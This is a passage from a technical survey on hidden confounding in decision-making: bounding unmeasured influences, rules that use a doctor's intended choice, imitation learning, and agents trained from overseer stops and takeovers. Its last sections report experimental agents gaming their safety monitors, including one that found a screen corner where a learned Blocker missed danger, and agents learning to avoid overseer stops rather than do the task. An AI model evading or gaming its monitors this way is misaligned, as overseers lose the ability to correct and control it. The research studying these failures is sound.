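The methods so far compare policies for future patients, but a hospital may also want to know whether a particular patient would have done better with different treatment. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study that question when a hidden condition affects the patient throughout. They bound the condition's influence on the patient's progress rather than its influence on the doctor. Their parameter, Δ, is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden condition could multiply or divide the odds of any next state.

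The method uses what happened to the patient as some evidence about the condition. If the patient's blood sugar behaved in a way that is common in diabetes, the method treats diabetes as more likely when comparing the alternatives. It then looks for the treatment plan with the best worst-case result. To keep the calculation manageable, it lets the worst case differ from step to step, as though the patient's condition could act differently each time, which makes the estimates more pessimistic than necessary.

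The test of the method used the sepsis simulator, with diabetes hidden and present in 20% of patients. Outcomes were scored from −10 for death to +10 for discharge. For ten diabetic patients whose treatment had been partly random, the new plans improved the score by 7.4 points on average, although the method had predicted only 3.4. For ten non-diabetic patients, the average improvement was 5.0 points, compared with a prediction of −0.5. The averages are rough because results had a spread of 7 to 11 points between patients, but they suggest that a policy can be useful even when its worst-case forecast is too low.

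### Choosing the parameter

In all these methods the analyst has to choose the sensitivity parameter, because the log doesn't determine it. The two imaginary hospitals described earlier have identical logs, but Γ is 4 in the one whose doctor sees severity and 1 in the one whose doctor tosses a coin. A critic can say that these methods merely replace the untestable assumption that there is no hidden reason with the untestable assumption that the hidden reason is no stronger than a chosen limit. An analyst who wants a particular answer can often choose a value that produces it.

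Analysts usually choose Γ by comparison with recorded facts. They remove one fact from the data, such as age, and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In Bruns-Smith and Zhou's example, the value for smoking is 1.5, so a clinician who doesn't believe that any unrecorded factor has twice the explanatory power of smoking might choose a Γ of 3. In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that removing most facts changed the odds by no more than about 20%, though removing age changed them more. They suggest training policies with several values of Γ and checking how each performs if the true value is higher. A policy trained with 1.14 remained safe up to a true value of 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding, whereas one trained with 1.05 could do substantial harm.

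Lally and colleagues set Δ the same way, by hiding each vital sign in turn and taking the largest effect. They could check the result because they knew how the simulator worked. The method did well for diabetic patients but was too cautious for the others.

Using this yardstick means assuming that the doctor's unrecorded reasons matter no more than the recorded ones, which is often doubtful in confounding by indication. Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a blood test often predicted survival better than its result, which suggests that clinicians' impressions can matter more than the measurements in the chart. In the example, every chart is identical, so removing a recorded fact changes nothing and the yardstick gives a Γ of 1. The method works best when the record already contains most of the doctor's reasons, which is when hidden reasons are least worrying.

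A more modest reply is to leave the parameter open and report the breaking point, the value at which the conclusion would no longer hold. In the example, the apparent harm from the drug disappears at Γ = 1.75, where both death rates could be 19.8%. This means a doctor treats some patients with a given chart 36% of the time and others with the same chart 64% of the time. An analyst can ask the doctors whether they distinguish between such patients at least that sharply. Doctors who recognize severe illness at the bedside would probably say that they do, and the analyst would know not to trust the log.

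A conclusion with a low breaking point may still be right, even though a moderate hidden reason could have produced the same data. A high breaking point isn't always reassuring either, as with the E-value of 18 in Rhee's stroke study, because the analysis may have failed to adjust for severity that was on record.

Evidence from outside the log can at least rule out values of Γ that are too small. Suppose a large trial in the same hospital found death rates of 18% with the drug and 24% without it. Those figures lie outside the ranges for any Γ below 2.33, so the hidden reasons must be at least that strong. The trial still wouldn't show that the true value is 4, and a hospital with the trial's results would no longer need the bounds to decide about that drug. The minimum would be useful for similar decisions by the same doctors, if the hospital has reason to think their unrecorded judgement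 matters about as much there.

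## Using the expert's intended choice as information, 2015 to 2026

The methods described so far treat a doctor's hidden reason as a source of bias to remove, avoid or bound. But the hidden reason is also knowledge about the patient, and the doctor's choice reveals some of it. Since 2015, researchers have developed decision rules that use this knowledge. The doctor first states an intended choice, meaning what he or she would do if left alone. Statisticians call this the natural treatment value. The rule takes the intended choice and the chart as inputs, then either keeps that choice or replaces it.

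### When a doctor beats a perfect trial

In the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, the drug helped everyone, so choosing the best treatment didn't require knowing who was severely ill. Suppose instead that the drug raises the risk of death in mild patients from 8% to 12%, but still lowers it in severe patients from 40% to 30%. The doctor treats 400 of the 500 severe patients and 100 of the 500 mild ones, as before, and 20.4% of all patients die.

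A rule based only on the chart can't tell these patients apart. Treating everyone gives a death rate of 21%, treating no one gives 24%, and treating a random share gives a rate in between. A flawless randomized trial with unlimited patients would find the 21% and 24% rates and so favor treating everyone, which would lead to six more deaths per thousand patients than the doctor's own choices. The trial's figures are correct, but they average over severe and mild patients, whom the doctor can partly distinguish.

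The intended choice divides the patients into two groups with different needs:

| Doctor's intended choice | Patients | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 400 severe, 100 mild | 26.4% | 33.6% |
| Do not treat | 100 severe, 400 mild | 15.6% | 14.4% |
| Everyone | 500 severe, 500 mild | 21.0% | 24.0% |

The best rule that uses both the chart and the intended choice follows the doctor in both groups, so its death rate is also 20.4%. Such a rule can do better than the doctor when patients have different charts. Suppose the hospital has another 1,000 patients, with a different chart, for whom the drug works as in the original example. The rule treats all of them and follows the doctor for the first 1,000, and 19.2% of the 2,000 patients die. The death rate would be 20.1% under the doctor alone and 19.5% under the best rule based only on charts.

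This works only if the doctor is fairly good at telling severe patients from mild ones. If the doctor treated 70% of the severe patients and 30% of the mild ones, treatment would slightly help even the group the doctor meant to leave untreated, and the best rule would be to treat everyone.

### From slot machines to patients

The idea comes from research on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino that exploits its customers' habits. Whether players are drunk and whether a machine is blinking affect which machine they choose, and the casino sets the payouts according to the same two facts.

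Suppose a casino has two slot machines, and half the players are drawn to each. Each machine pays out 15% of the time to players drawn to it and 45% of the time to players drawn to the other. Players who follow their instincts win 15% of the time. An algorithm that tries the machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, which gives it no basis for preferring either. But players who notice which machine attracts them, and then play the other, win 45% of the time, even if they don't know how the casino sets the payouts.

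Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, point out that an algorithm that averages over the hidden factors can have infinite regret, where regret is the total shortfall from the best strategy. In the casino, the algorithm falls another 15 percentage points behind on every play, however long it learns.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, extended this reasoning to an agent that makes repeated decisions alongside a human who sees different things. An ordinary agent chooses its action from the recorded states s and its own earlier actions x. What they call a counterfactual agent also uses the human's intended choices x′, including the current one:

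xₜ = π(s₁, …, sₜ; x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; x′₁, …, x′ₜ)

For a single decision, it picks the action x with the highest

E[Yₓ | s, x′]

where Yₓ is the reward that would follow action x. This is a counterfactual question because x can differ from x′. The agent compares the possible actions in situations where the human was about to do x′.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best counterfactual agent never does worse than the best agent that ignores the human, because a counterfactual agent can also ignore the human. They also prove that the human adds nothing if only recorded facts influence the human's choice, since the choice then gives the agent no information about hidden facts. The human can be unnecessary in other cases too. In the original example of 1,000 patients, the doctor acts on a hidden reason, but treating everyone is best whatever the doctor intends.

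A human who makes bad decisions can still be useful to an agent. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a physician who decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, while the agent sees only the hormone level. At either hormone level, giving the drug and withholding it work equally well on average over mood and wealth, so an agent without the physician's input can do no better than chance. The physician uses mood and wealth in exactly the wrong way, so the chosen treatment gives a good result 10% to 30% of the time, while the alternative would do so 70% to 90% of the time.

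Over the whole simulation, the physician scored 4,649, random treatment 12,147 and the best agent that ignored the physician 12,162. The counterfactual agent scored 19,650 by always doing the opposite of what the physician intended. The researchers built the example to be extreme, so it is little evidence about real physicians. It does show that an agent can benefit from a physician's intended choice even when that choice is wrong, because the benefit depends on how much the choice reveals about the patient.

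Because asking a human every time is burdensome, Zhang and Bareinboim also designed an agent with a limited budget for advice. It scored 13,023 when it could ask 10% of the time, 15,580 at 50%, and 18,736 at 90%. The gain was roughly proportional to the budget because the physician's choice was equally informative at both hormone levels. In a hospital where the choice was informative only for certain charts, an agent could avoid more requests by asking only about those.

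### The superoptimal rule

Statisticians reached the same idea through research on how treatment affects the people who choose it. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, call the best rule based on the chart and the intended choice "superoptimal", because it does at least as well as the best rule based on the chart alone. It also does at least as well as the doctors, since always following them is one of the rules it could have been. With Y = 1 for death, L for the recorded facts and A for the intended choice, the superoptimal rule picks the treatment a with the lowest

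E[Yᵃ | A = a′, L = l]

where a′ is what the doctor intends for this patient.

The log supplies half of what the rule needs. In the altered example, it contains the death rate with treatment among patients the doctor would treat (26.4%) and the death rate without treatment among the others (14.4%). The analyst can find the other two rates by subtraction if a trial has shown what happens when everyone or no one gets the drug. For patients with the same chart, and a different from a′,

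E[Yᵃ | A = a′] = (E[Yᵃ] − E[Y | A = a] · P(A = a)) / P(A = a′)

If all patients were treated, 21% would die. The half whom the doctor would treat anyway account for 13.2 of those 21 percentage points. The other half must account for the remaining 7.8, so 15.6% of them would die if treated, as in the table.

This calculation works even if the chart omits some of the doctor's reasons. It assumes that a treatment has the same effect whether the doctor or the rule chose it, that doctors sometimes choose each treatment for every type of chart, and that the log and the trial describe the same population. An instrument or a pair of proxies can replace the trial, but each requires its own assumptions. The subtraction works only for two treatments. With three, it gives a combined figure for two groups of patients, and the analyst can't separate their results.

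An ordinary trial assigns treatments without recording what the doctor would have done, so it is not enough without the log. Stensrud and colleagues suggest adding a third arm in which doctors choose, as in some trials of patients' preferences. Investigators could also ask for the doctor's choice before each randomization, which would fill in the whole table directly and require fewer patients. A three-arm trial would need about 71,000 patients in both the doctor's arm and the treat-everyone arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the doctor's 20.4% and the 21% from treating everyone. A trial that recorded intended choices would need about 28,000 in each arm to show that treatment harms the patients the doctor would leave untreated.

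For each type of chart, the rule depends on how the death rate under the doctor's choices compares with the rates from treating everyone and from treating no one. If the doctor's rate is lower than both, the rule is to follow the doctor. If it lies between them, the rule is to ignore the doctor and use whichever of the two policies has the lower death rate. If it is higher than both, the rule is to do the opposite of what the doctor intends. The comparison works because treating no one, for example, differs from the doctor's practice only for patients the doctor would treat, so any difference in deaths must come from them.

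If a doctor in the altered example made the wrong choices, treating 100 severe patients and 400 mild ones, 24.6% of patients would die. Doing the opposite of what the doctor chose would lower the death rate to 20.4%. A hospital that found such a pattern would presumably want to know the cause before telling doctors to act against their own judgement. Stensrud and colleagues suggest using the method to look for unnoticed harm caused by medical practice.

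Their results also reveal a contradiction in some arguments about algorithms. If the chart contains every reason that matters, the superoptimal rule is the same as the best chart-only rule. Doctors who say they should be free to overrule an algorithm because they can see more than the chart are disputing the assumption, behind many such algorithms, that no reasons are hidden. If the superoptimal rule does better than the chart-only rule, the doctors are right that the chart is incomplete, but their decisions may still be wrong.

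### Prompt admission to intensive care

Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 British hospitals. Doctors had admitted 10,478 of them to intensive care within four hours. The chart data were age, sex and an organ failure score. Since there was no trial, they used the number of occupied intensive care beds as an instrument, assuming that a full unit affects survival only by making prompt admission less likely.

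| Rule for prompt admission | Estimated seven-day survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 86% (85–86%) |
| Best rule from the chart | 93% (40–100%) |
| Superoptimal rule | 97% (77–100%) |
| Superoptimal rule that also uses bed occupancy | 98% (77–100%) |

Bed occupancy can help because it changes what we can infer from a doctor's choice. If doctors admit everyone when beds are plentiful but only the most severe patients when beds are scarce, a doctor's intention to admit a patient on a busy day is a sign of severe illness. Without the doctor's choice, the number of occupied beds gives no information about the patient.

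The estimates are too imprecise to show that either kind of rule would save lives, since the intervals extend well below the doctors' 86%. A rise to 97% would also mean cutting deaths within seven days from 14% to 3%, and it is hard to believe that changing admission decisions alone could do that. The study demonstrates the calculations on real records, and the researchers caution against strong conclusions.

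### When the data give only a range

Knowing the intended choice can settle a decision even when the average effect of treatment is uncertain. Stensrud and colleagues revisit a trial of vitamin A in 450 villages in northern Sumatra. Randomly chosen villages received supplements for young children, but not every child there took them. The data allow an average effect on one-year survival anywhere from a fall of 19.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, so they can't show whether every child should be given vitamin A. For children who would take it when offered, however, the estimate is a single figure, a gain of 0.3 points. The subtraction works for these children because nobody in the other villages could get the supplement. For the rest, the effect could be anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 0.7.

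In *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2025) work out such ranges in general and show that the same thing can happen under Tan's limit on the odds of treatment. Knowing the doctor's intended choice helps because the log already contains one of the two outcomes in each group. For patients the doctor would treat, only the death rate without treatment is uncertain, whereas both rates are uncertain for a rule based on the chart alone.

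With a sensitivity parameter of 4 in the altered example, patients the doctor would treat have a death rate of 26.4% with the drug and between 3.6% and 57.6% without it. Those the doctor would not treat have a death rate of 14.4% without the drug and between 6.6% and 81.6% with it. Both ranges are too wide to justify overruling the doctor, so a cautious rule that overrules the doctor only when the whole range favours doing so would follow the doctor, and 20.4% of patients would die. Under the best baseline available to Kallus and Zhou's method, 21% would die.

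### Deciding when to leave the choice to a doctor

A hospital may prefer to have doctors decide some cases and an algorithm decide the rest. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) describes a system that learns from a confounded log how to divide the cases. Based on the chart, a router either defers to a human, who then decides alone, or lets the algorithm choose the treatment. The log shows directly how well humans do with each type of chart. The algorithm's performance is uncertain because hidden reasons influenced the logged choices, so the system trains the router and the treatment policy together for the worst case that the sensitivity parameter allows.

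In the altered example, an ordinary deferral system would make the naive learner's mistake and send every case to an algorithm that treats no one. Under that algorithm, 24% of patients would die, compared with 20.4% under the doctor. With a sensitivity parameter of 4, the worst-case death rates are 36% for treating no one and 54% for treating everyone, so Gao and Yin's approach would leave these patients to the doctor. It would do the same with any parameter above about 1.83, but with a smaller one it would make the same mistake as the ordinary system.

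If the true risks were known, the best router would defer to the human whenever the human's expected harm plus the cost of the human's time was lower than the algorithm's expected harm. Gao and Yin conclude that humans may be irreplaceable for some cases even with the best possible algorithm. Unlike a superoptimal rule, the router doesn't take the human's intended choice as an input, so it can't reverse that choice. But humans spend no time on the cases that go to the algorithm.

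Gao and Yin tested the system mainly with simulated experts. In one test, the hidden fact was whether treatment would be better for that person, and the experts tended to use it correctly. This favours deferral, since real experts may have extra information but not use it well. The combined system beat both humans and algorithms when the assumed parameter was close to the true one, while a cautious algorithm working alone almost never beat the humans. In tests based on loan applications and the International Stroke Trial, setting the parameter too high reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

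A further test used real judgements from five people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not. The system did best over a wide range of parameters. But the researchers created the confounding themselves, by deleting some of the best outcomes from one group and some of the worst from the other, and they invented the penalties for a wrong label. The test shows that the method can cope with human errors, which don't follow a neat formula, but it doesn't show how the method would handle the hidden reasons of practising doctors.

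### When the doctor's answers change

A superoptimal rule needs an expert's intended choice in every case where that choice could affect the decision, so a hospital can't replace the expert with an algorithm trained on their past decisions. The expert also has to choose before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Otherwise the choice may partly reflect the recommendation and provide less information about the patient.

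Stensrud and colleagues describe a way for doctors to keep their intentions private. The algorithm can display its advice for each possible intention, such as "if you plan to admit this patient, do so; if you don't, reconsider". The doctor then makes the final decision. But the guarantee applies only if the doctor follows the advice, and doctors who see it may not make better decisions. Testing this would require recording their intended choices before and after they see the advice.

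The guarantee also requires doctors to form their intentions as they did when the researchers collected the data. This is hard to ensure because the rule itself may change how doctors think. For the doctor whose choices were backwards in the altered example, the rule reverses every choice and lowers the death rate from 24.6% to 20.4%. If the doctor then learns from the mistake and starts to favour the severe patients, but the rule keeps reversing every choice, the death rate returns to 24.6%.

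Doctors might also stop thinking carefully because an algorithm makes the final decision. If the doctor in the altered example began to answer at random, a rule that followed those answers would lose 22.5% of patients, more than if it treated everyone. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have chosen if they had not heard about the study's results. That may work for a while, but doctors would have to keep reporting a judgement they no longer hold. A chart-only rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what doctors intend.

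### Following the doctor first

The problem is worse when decisions repeat. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that doctors who can't act on their choices have little incentive to state them or even think about them, and that repeatedly overruling doctors may make their answers less reliable. They propose letting doctors treat the patient without interference at first, then handing over to an algorithm. Until the handover, the doctor's intended choices are the treatments the patient received, so nobody has to ask what the doctor would have done.

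The algorithm decides when to take over for each patient. It then uses the chart, the doctor's earlier choices and the choice the doctor was about to make at the handover. The best rule of this kind does at least as well as either the doctors or the best chart-only algorithm, because it could let the doctors continue to the end or take over at the start. This approach suits treatments for which the chart contains little information at first and improves as test results come in. In a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs, for example, physicians chose the doses for 79% of the patients in the computer's arm during the first three weeks. Patients in that arm had clotting closer to the target than those under usual care, although the trial can't show whether the delayed handover was the reason.

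Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud tested the method on synthetic data modelled on a trial for chronic back pain, with one treatment decision at the start and another after three months. Higher scores mean less pain. Doctors scored 9.80, the best chart-only rule 9.88 and the combined rule 10.10. When the researchers changed how the hidden factor affected the treatments' results, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on what the doctors know and how it bears on treatment, and researchers have to assume both in a simulation.

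A log and an ordinary trial together are enough to find the superoptimal rule for a single decision, but for repeated decisions the analyst also needs to know what happens when random assignment begins after a doctor has already made some of the choices. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud propose a trial that patients can enter at different times. At each decision, chance determines whether the doctor keeps choosing the patient's treatment or the patient moves into the randomized part. With two treatments, and ignoring differences between charts, this design has seven arms for two decisions and 63 for five, compared with four and 32 in a conventional sequential trial.

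## Agents trained on demonstrations, stops and takeovers, 2017 to 2026

Rules that use an expert's intended choice require the expert to state that choice before anyone acts. People who train robots usually have only recordings of an expert doing the task, or a log of when an overseer stopped the agent or took over. For recordings, researchers have worked out exactly when copying fails because the expert acted for a reason the agent can't see. Most methods for learning from corrections assume that the overseer reacts to things the agent can also see.

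### When copying an expert works

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a car that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human drivers could see. In a simplified version where every variable is either yes or no, the right move depends on both the tail light and the traffic, and the drivers always make it. In the footage, they seem to accelerate at random half the time. A car that reproduces this pattern perfectly makes the right move half the time, and so does any other policy that uses only the footage.

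The engineers can't estimate which moves work best either, because nobody recorded how well each driver did. All they can hope for is to match the drivers. Zhang and Kumor's term for this is "imitable". An expert's performance is imitable if the log determines a policy π that gives the same outcomes as the expert in every environment that fits the causal diagram:

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

Here Y is the outcome, and do(π) means that an agent following π replaces the expert.

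To test for this, Zhang and colleagues erase the arrows that lead out of the action X, which leaves only the backdoor paths between action and outcome. The expert is imitable if and only if some set Z of facts the agent can observe blocks all of those paths. The agent should then choose each action as often as the expert did in the same circumstances, with probability P(X | Z). This works because, once Z is known, the expert's choice gives no further information about what would have happened anyway. They add that the data in a particular log sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone does not.

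The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's move and whether that move is right. If it affected only the driver's move, the copy would do as well as the driver. The example of 1,000 patients with identical charts also fails the test, which is why the copier did worse than the doctor.

Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which an agent can learn the effect of every action from the log but still cannot match the expert with any policy. Similarly, treating patients according to a flawless trial couldn't match the doctor's results once the drug harmed mild patients.

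An agent can match an expert without sensing everything the expert senses, if it can see what the expert's senses were responding to. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which there may be cars in front of the driver, behind and to the side. A horn sounds if the number of occupied positions is odd, an artificial rule that keeps the arithmetic simple. The human driver reacts to the horn and is always right. The learner has no microphone, but with cameras on every side it can work out from the other cars whether the horn sounded, and it matches the driver. Without side cameras, every policy is right only half the time.

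### Copying a series of decisions

An agent that makes several decisions in a row can fail even when it has all the information the expert used for one of them. Suppose an expert makes two yes-or-no moves, and there are two coins the agent can't see. The task succeeds if the moves differ when the first coin shows heads and match when it shows tails. The expert's first move is yes if the second coin shows heads. A signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the expert's second move is yes if they do. This always succeeds. The agent can see the signal and copy the second move exactly, but that move works only with the right first move, which the agent has to guess, so it succeeds half the time.

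Kumor and colleagues solve the problem by working backwards from the last decision. At each step they redraw the diagram as though the agent were already making the later decisions, then look for facts that close the backdoor paths. A decision passes if such facts exist, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the agent makes the later ones. They prove that an agent can be sure of matching the expert only if every decision passes.

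The second way lets an agent recover from a choice it can't copy. For example, a driver might pick a lane after hearing a traffic report and pick again at a junction, where a camera can read the signs. If only the lane at the junction matters, the agent can choose its first lane at random, as long as it bases the second choice on the signs and not on its current lane.

Both tests need a correct causal diagram. Engineers can usually list the sensors a car lacks, but it is much harder to include the influence of an impression that the expert couldn't describe.

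### Separating intention from noise

A recording can leave out factors that affected the demonstrator's actions but were not reasons for them. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, contrasts a stop sign that the driver sees but the car's sensors miss with a steady wind that pushes a small aircraft off course. Unlike the driver's stop, the pilot's swerves are unintended. An agent that copies them will fly worse than the pilot, because the wind will push it too.

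An agent that can't see the stop sign can sometimes infer it, for instance from all the other cars slowing down. Basing each action on everything that has happened so far should therefore help in principle. But an expert's last action is usually a good predictor of the next one, so an agent trained on recordings may learn mainly to repeat itself. Swamy calls this the latching effect, and it can make a car that starts to turn keep turning. At the start of a drive, the agent hasn't seen enough to act well, and it then treats its own poor first moves as though the expert had made them. In simulated control tasks, access to the past could make agents trained only on recordings perform worse, but it didn't harm agents that practised during training and compared their own runs with the expert's.

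Wind requires a different remedy. Suppose a pilot always steers back by half the distance the craft has strayed, and a gust that has just pushed the craft one metre to the left pushes it another metre left during the next movement. If gusts and earlier drift contribute equally to the craft's position, the effects of the pilot's steering and the continuing gusts cancel exactly. Position and movement are then unrelated in the log, and an agent trained to copy the pilot learns not to steer.

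The craft's position before the gust can serve as an instrument. For every metre further left the craft was before the gust, it is on average a metre further left now, and the logged movement is half a metre further to the right. Dividing the difference in movement by the difference in current position gives the pilot's true rule, which is to move half a metre right for every metre the craft is to the left. Dividing two differences gave the effect of coxibs in the same way.

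*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* extends this idea to logs that contain both problems. It models the logged action as

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is what only the expert sees and εₜ is noise that neither the expert nor the agent sees. An airline's pricing staff, for example, know about seasonal events that are missing from the data (u), while changes in operating costs that the staff don't yet know about also move the actual prices (ε). The method assumes that noise has no connection with noise k steps earlier. It then looks for a policy π, based on the full history hₜ, that satisfies

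E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The policy's errors must average zero whatever the older history was. The algorithm first learns to predict recent events and the expert's action from that older history, then trains the policy on those predictions.

This removes the noise but not the hidden reason, so the agent learns the expert's average action over all the hidden facts that fit the history. If the agent can't tell from the history whether there is a stop sign, the average of stopping and driving on may be to drive at half speed, which no expert would do. The method did better than earlier ones on simulated tasks, including robot control, but it needs noise that adds to the action and fades within a known time. If the noise lasts long, the older history is a weak instrument because it is only weakly related to the present.

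### Estimating how much is missing

Engineers may not know whether their recordings leave out anything important. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) try to measure this from the expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would make someone's actions sensible. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but nobody records blood pressure. In the usual analysis, B appears to be better and the doctors appear to be wrong a quarter of the time. If one trusts the doctors, a better conclusion is that they knew something missing from the data.

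Benac and colleagues ask how small that missing information could be. They give each patient or episode n an adjustment zₙ to the inferred goal and solve

minimize Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ distance(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded state, aₙₜ the expert's action and π* the best policy for the adjusted goal. The constant ζ sets how closely the policy must match the expert. The method first finds the goal that best explains the actions from recorded facts alone, then holds that goal fixed while finding the smallest adjustments. Otherwise, behaviour that the recorded facts already explain could be attributed to the adjustments.

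In tests, the adjustments grew in proportion to the information the researchers removed, and removing unimportant facts had little effect. The method can't recover the missing facts, and its results depend on trusting the expert. It would report the same amount of missing information in both of the imaginary hospitals with identical logs, even though the doctor in one of them was only tossing a coin. It shows how much information it would take to explain the actions, but not whether that information affected anyone's outcome.

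### Predicting what an overseer would block

An agent that learns only from recordings of an expert can drift into situations the expert never faced, where it has no example to copy. Corrections help because the overseer responds to situations the agent itself reaches.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, even early in training. A human watched it play a video game in slow motion and blocked any action about to cause one. Each block replaced the action with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours of this, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have stepped in. They set it to block even when the estimated probability was low, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a needless block.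 The Blocker then permanently replaced the human.

No catastrophes occurred in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where they were simple to recognize. In *Road Runner*, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed badly. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level, and after 16 million frames it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

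Agents trained by the human with large penalties but not blocked afterwards never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this was because they forgot how bad the catastrophes were after avoiding them for a while.

The human's time is a serious obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong* this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 decisions, so the human would need to watch for about 110 days. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a newer way to reduce this work on physical robots. A second agent learns when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, and a human stays available as a last resort.

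Everything the human reacted to in these games was on the screen, so they provide little evidence about hidden reasons. In the 1,000 delivery-robot episodes with identical sensor readings, half of which had ice on the ramp, the overseer corrected the robot half the time. A Blocker trained on that log would estimate a 50% chance of correction for every episode, so it would step in always or never, depending on its threshold. With a low threshold, it would always step in, which would keep failures down to 18% if its corrections worked as well as the overseer's, but the robot would never finish a delivery by itself. Relabeling the log wouldn't help, because the labels are already right and the sensor readings don't show the ice.

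### Treating a correction as a penalty

Overseers are often better at noticing a mistake than at fixing it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong earlier, but doesn't show the car how to drive. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore train the agent on the timing of corrections. The step just before an overseer intervenes earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. The agent needs no other description of the task, and the overseer's actions don't have to be good.

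The overseer must, however, be more likely to step in when the agent is doing something bad. In simulations, Luo and colleagues had the overseer step in with 95% probability if

Q(s, overseer's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ

and with 5% probability otherwise. Q is the value that the overseer assigns to an action in state s, and δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the overseer minds. The overseer can judge well and still act badly, because the judgement and the action come from different policies.

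The results depended heavily on when the overseer stepped in. In a simulated walking task, the overseer performed at only about 20% of the reference level. The agent reached 103% of the reference level when the overseer stepped in for good reasons and 19% when the overseer did so at random. A widely used method that copies the overseer's corrections reached 12%. But on a hopping task, agents averaged 91% even with random corrections, so something other than timing must explain much of that score. With a real person supervising, a robot arm using the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded every time.

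This approach doesn't compare the outcomes of corrected and uncorrected episodes, so it avoids the naive learner's mistake of concluding that corrections cause failure. But it treats every correction as a judgment of the agent's last action, when the overseer may have been reacting to conditions such as ice.

### The lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that training an agent only to avoid corrections can also fail when the agent sees everything the overseer sees. They trained a simulated spacecraft with an overseer that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Landing gently and staying in the air both avoid a stop, and the agent trained only to avoid stops learned to keep away from the ground.

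Their analysis describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state s and action a, written d(s, a). If φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer steps in, the policy's rate of intervention is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The set of possible d is a polytope, and the policies with the lowest rate of stops form one of its faces. If the overseer stops every action except the best one, that face is a single point, and avoiding stops fully determines the right behaviour. An overseer who stops only one bad action in one state leaves a large face that includes many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face. When the gap is large, no method can pick a good policy from the stops alone.

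The agent therefore needs another source of information about the task. Their method starts from an earlier policy π₀, which may come from copying demonstrations, and maximizes

E[Σₜ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)))]

where KL measures how far the new policy departs from the old one and ω sets the cost of departing. An agent with some idea of how to land then keeps trying to land while it learns to do so without a stop. When the researchers used an earlier policy that had itself learned only to avoid stops, the method barely improved on it.

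They also tested late and unreliable overseers on the landing task:

| Overseer | Landings with stop avoidance alone | Landings when the agent stays close to π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

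The figures for stop avoidance alone are rough, with margins of about 20 points either way in most rows. All the overseers were simulated, so the study can't show how informative people's stops are.

A programmer can unintentionally give an agent an incentive to avoid its overseer through the way the learning algorithm handles stops. When the algorithm treated a stop as the end of all future reward, the agent learned to avoid stops even though the researchers had set the penalty to zero, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by letting the algorithm keep counting the value of the state in which the stop occurred.

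### What a hidden reason would change

In this analysis, the chance of a stop depends only on the state and action that the agent sees. With a hidden reason u, the overseer would follow φ(s, a, u), and the log would show only an average:

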